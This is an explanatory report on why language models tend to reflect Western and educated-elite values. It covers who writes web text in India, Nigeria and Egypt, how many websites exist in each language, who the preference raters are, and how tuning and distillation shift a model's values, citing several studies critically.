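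In India, the gap in internet access between town and country has narrowed. The National Statistics Office found in early 2025 that 86 per cent of households had internet access at home. An earlier government survey, described in Rediff Money's *Rural Youth Internet Access* (2024), found that 82 per cent of rural people aged 15 to 24 could use the internet, compared with 92 per cent of urban people the same age. But people who are online don't necessarily write there. According to Factly's *Data*, only 43.5 per cent of Indians aged 15 and over can send or receive an email.

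Van Wyk-Khosa, Ndumbu and Krönke (2025) warn in *Africa's digital divide is closing* that people in the Global South could become passive consumers of the internet. Their concern is economic, but people who only watch videos also add little to the text that models learn from. Educated urban people therefore very likely write a disproportionate share of Nigerian and Indian text. This is an inference, because these surveys measure who has access, not who wrote the web pages in a training set.

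The amount of text also varies enormously by language. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, compared each language's share of websites with its share of the world's native speakers:

| Language | Share of websites | Share of people who speak it natively |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49.7% | 4.7% |
| Hindi | 0.04% | 4.3% |
| Swahili | 0.0015% | 0.07% |
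| Hausa | 0.0001% | 0.67% |

English has more than a thousand times as many websites per native speaker as Hindi. Indians write some of the English sites, so a model may learn about India largely from foreigners and the minority of Indians who speak English.

Even within one country, texts in different varieties of a language can express different views. Keleg notes that the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia article on "Arab" links Arabs to the Gulf and the Levant and excludes Egypt. The Modern Standard Arabic article is closer to the view that Arabs share one culture. A model trained mostly on Standard Arabic would be trained on less text that expresses a separate Egyptian identity, though the articles don't show which social classes hold either view.

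### More text, better answers

Kazemi and colleagues tested whether the amount of text in a language predicts how accurately a model reproduces the values of that language's speakers. They asked two OpenAI models 94 World Values Survey questions in 21 languages, telling the models to answer as a citizen of the relevant country. A language's share of websites, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in error rates for GPT-4-turbo and 44 per cent for the newer GPT-4o.

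The measured correlation doesn't establish that a lack of text causes the errors. The languages with the fewest websites, such as Hausa, Amharic and Shona, are spoken in countries whose values are far from Western ones. A model that gave Western answers would do badly there however much text it was trained on. The researchers also left out Mandarin, which had an unusually high error rate despite having far more websites than Hindi. Including it would probably have weakened the correlation.

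The error measure may also have inflated the pattern. It counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the national average by at least half of that average. Nigerians rate divorce at 2.5 on average, so a model that answers 4 has made an error. Where the average is 7, an answer of 10 is not an error, although it is twice as far away. Countries where most people choose "never justifiable" have low averages, so they will have higher error rates even if the model's answers are equally close.

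GPT-4o did better in Hindi and Swahili than expected, given how few websites use those languages. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the widespread use of English in India and Kenya explains this. If so, the model learned about both countries partly from people educated enough to write in English, which would make it more likely to answer like the local elite by default. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the experiment measured imitation rather than default answers.

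A model that is fluent in a language does not necessarily share its speakers' values. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked six models in Danish, Dutch, Portuguese and English to imagine the answers of ten random people, without naming a country. Answers in Danish, for example, should have resembled those of Danes if text in a language determined a model's values, or those of Americans if tuning in English did. Five models were closer to Americans than to Dutch people in Dutch, and three were closer to Americans than to Danes in Danish, but none was closer to Americans in Portuguese. Google's models matched local values better as their language skills improved, while OpenAI's did so only in English and matched them less well in Dutch.

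*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) describes research in which models convert other languages into a shared internal representation biased towards English, then translate the result back. This process could bring Western values into a Hindi reply, but a representation of a sentence's meaning does not necessarily include an opinion about it.

Western values can also enter through text in other languages. Nguyen and Ahmad cite a 2024 study by Naous and others, which found that models defaulted to Western cultural references in Arabic, even when trained only on Arabic. One possible explanation is that Arabic websites contain plenty of foreign news and translated writing. More Arabic text would then bring a model closer to Egyptians only if that text represented their own views well.

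### Who the raters are

PRISM, a public dataset of people's preferences between model replies, was meant to include a wide range of cultures. Yet Keleg found that only 51 of its 1,500 participants lived in the Middle East. Of these, 47 lived in Israel, two in Turkey, and one each in Sudan and Kuwait. Only 14 participants in the whole dataset described themselves as Middle Eastern or Arab. Even if all 14 had degrees, they would be too few to show what educated Arabs prefer, let alone how their preferences differ from those of other Arabs.

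Community Alignment had a much larger group of Indian annotators, most of them young men with post-secondary education. This shows that educated people can dominate a preference dataset from a non-Western country, but not that they dominate the private datasets behind commercial models.

Companies hire data workers in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and India, often through contractors, but outsiders know little about these workers' education or whether they come from cities. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) note in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that OpenAI described the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Most datasets of human preferences released since then include no such information.

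Even if every rater were a Nairobi graduate, the model might not acquire their values. Suppose a rater who disapproves of divorce compares two replies to someone thinking of leaving their spouse. One urges reconciliation, and the other sets out the options without judging. If the company tells raters that replies should not moralise, the rater must choose the second or risk losing the work, so the rating reflects the company's policy. Raters have more influence when instructions are vague, or when a project collects their own preferences, as PRISM and Community Alignment do.

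Raters' values also have little effect when the replies they compare express similar values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that the preferred and rejected replies in standard datasets usually expressed nearly the same values.

Many open models learned from ratings given by another model instead of a person. Three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied learned from GPT-4's ratings. According to Keleg, all but two of the specialised Arabic models learned only from example answers, which developers had machine-translated or adapted from other datasets. Keleg also criticises a test of "Arabic culture" for which a GPT model wrote more than 8,000 true-or-false statements. The test marks as false the statement that men and women can sit together in cafés, which many people in Cairo would call true.

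### What changes during tuning

Comparing models before and after tuning helps to separate the influence of the original text from that of examples, ratings and rules. Ryan and colleagues did this with 245 opinion questions that people in seven countries had answered. The table shows how much closer Llama 2 was to Americans than to three other publics, in percentage points:

| Compared with | Before tuning | After tuning |
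|---|---|---|
| Jordanians | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Chinese people | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigerians | −2.5 | 3.5 |

After tuning, all the models went from being closer to Nigerians to being closer to Americans. Their closeness to Americans compared with Germans and Australians barely changed, so the shift was towards Western publics in general. This suggests that tuning adds a Western lean beyond what the original text produces. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models often spread their answers almost evenly over the options, so the apparent match with Nigerians may only mean that Nigerians' answers were more varied. The comparison also used whole national populations, so it doesn't show whether the tuned models moved towards graduates in every country.

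Tuning has several stages, and the one that trains a model on example answers seems to matter most. Bhatia and colleagues tuned small Llama and Qwen models on two popular sets of examples, then asked them about subjects such as immigration. Tuning one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of synthetic examples, the share of neutral answers hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points.

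Later training on preferences had less effect. One common method changed stances on abortion, immigration and climate change by at most 13 points, while another raised support on climate change by 27. Preference training could reshape a model much more when the researchers built a dataset in which the two replies being compared clearly differed in values.

Adding a few local raters at the end of training probably would not change a model's outlook. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with American opinions, one widely used preference method left a model close to its existing lean even when the new data represented both groups equally. To undo an extreme lean, a clear majority of the new opinions had to come from the other side. A second round of training on balanced example answers did remove the lean.

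Raters' preferences may also fail to spread to topics that tuning doesn't cover. Ryan and colleagues tested Starling, a reward model trained on GPT-4's ratings, on 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched Americans' ranking in opinion polls (a correlation of 0.85 with a 2023 poll). But the ranking from the chat model tuned with Starling did not shift to match and stayed close to the base model's.

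Tuning also pushes different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined situations in which a user's wishes conflict with local customs. Tuning made Llama more likely to side with the user but made DeepSeek and Mistral models more likely to follow custom.

### Why Chinese models resemble Americans

Chinese models are a natural test of whether developers' nationality or government rules determine a model's values. China has required its models to reflect socialist values since 2023. Yet the Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested leaned towards Americans almost as much as the American models did. On the World Values Survey questions, the average lean was 0.30 on their similarity measure, and 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. All four Chinese models that Nguyen and Ahmad mapped were further towards self-expression than Claude Sonnet 4.6, although exact positions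 on the map are unreliable.

These results are weaker evidence about written rules than about developers' location, because socialist values don't imply an obvious answer to questions on topics like divorce. A question about the Communist Party might give a very different result.

Rules that companies share could help explain the resemblance. Haslett and colleagues point out that developers commonly train models to be harmless, and that Americans rated caring for others and avoiding harm above any other moral concern, while Chinese people gave this concern only average ratings. They add that such training may not explain the models' tolerance of homosexuality. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, quoted by Kazemi and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged that it had designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English and from an American point of view. Neither Haslett's nor Kazemi's study isolates the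 effect of such rules, so whether they contribute is conjecture.

Another explanation is distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek used its models in this way. Liu and colleagues showed that distillation can transmit values even when the training material contains no explicit opinion questions. They gave a Llama model a lean towards one American group, then trained smaller models from three families on its answers to ordinary tasks, and the smaller models acquired the same lean.

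A Chinese company could therefore import American values while teaching its model to write code or solve mathematics problems. It is unknown whether this happened with the models that Haslett and colleagues tested, because the models' developers have not published the training data. Even if it did, that would not explain how the American models acquired those values.
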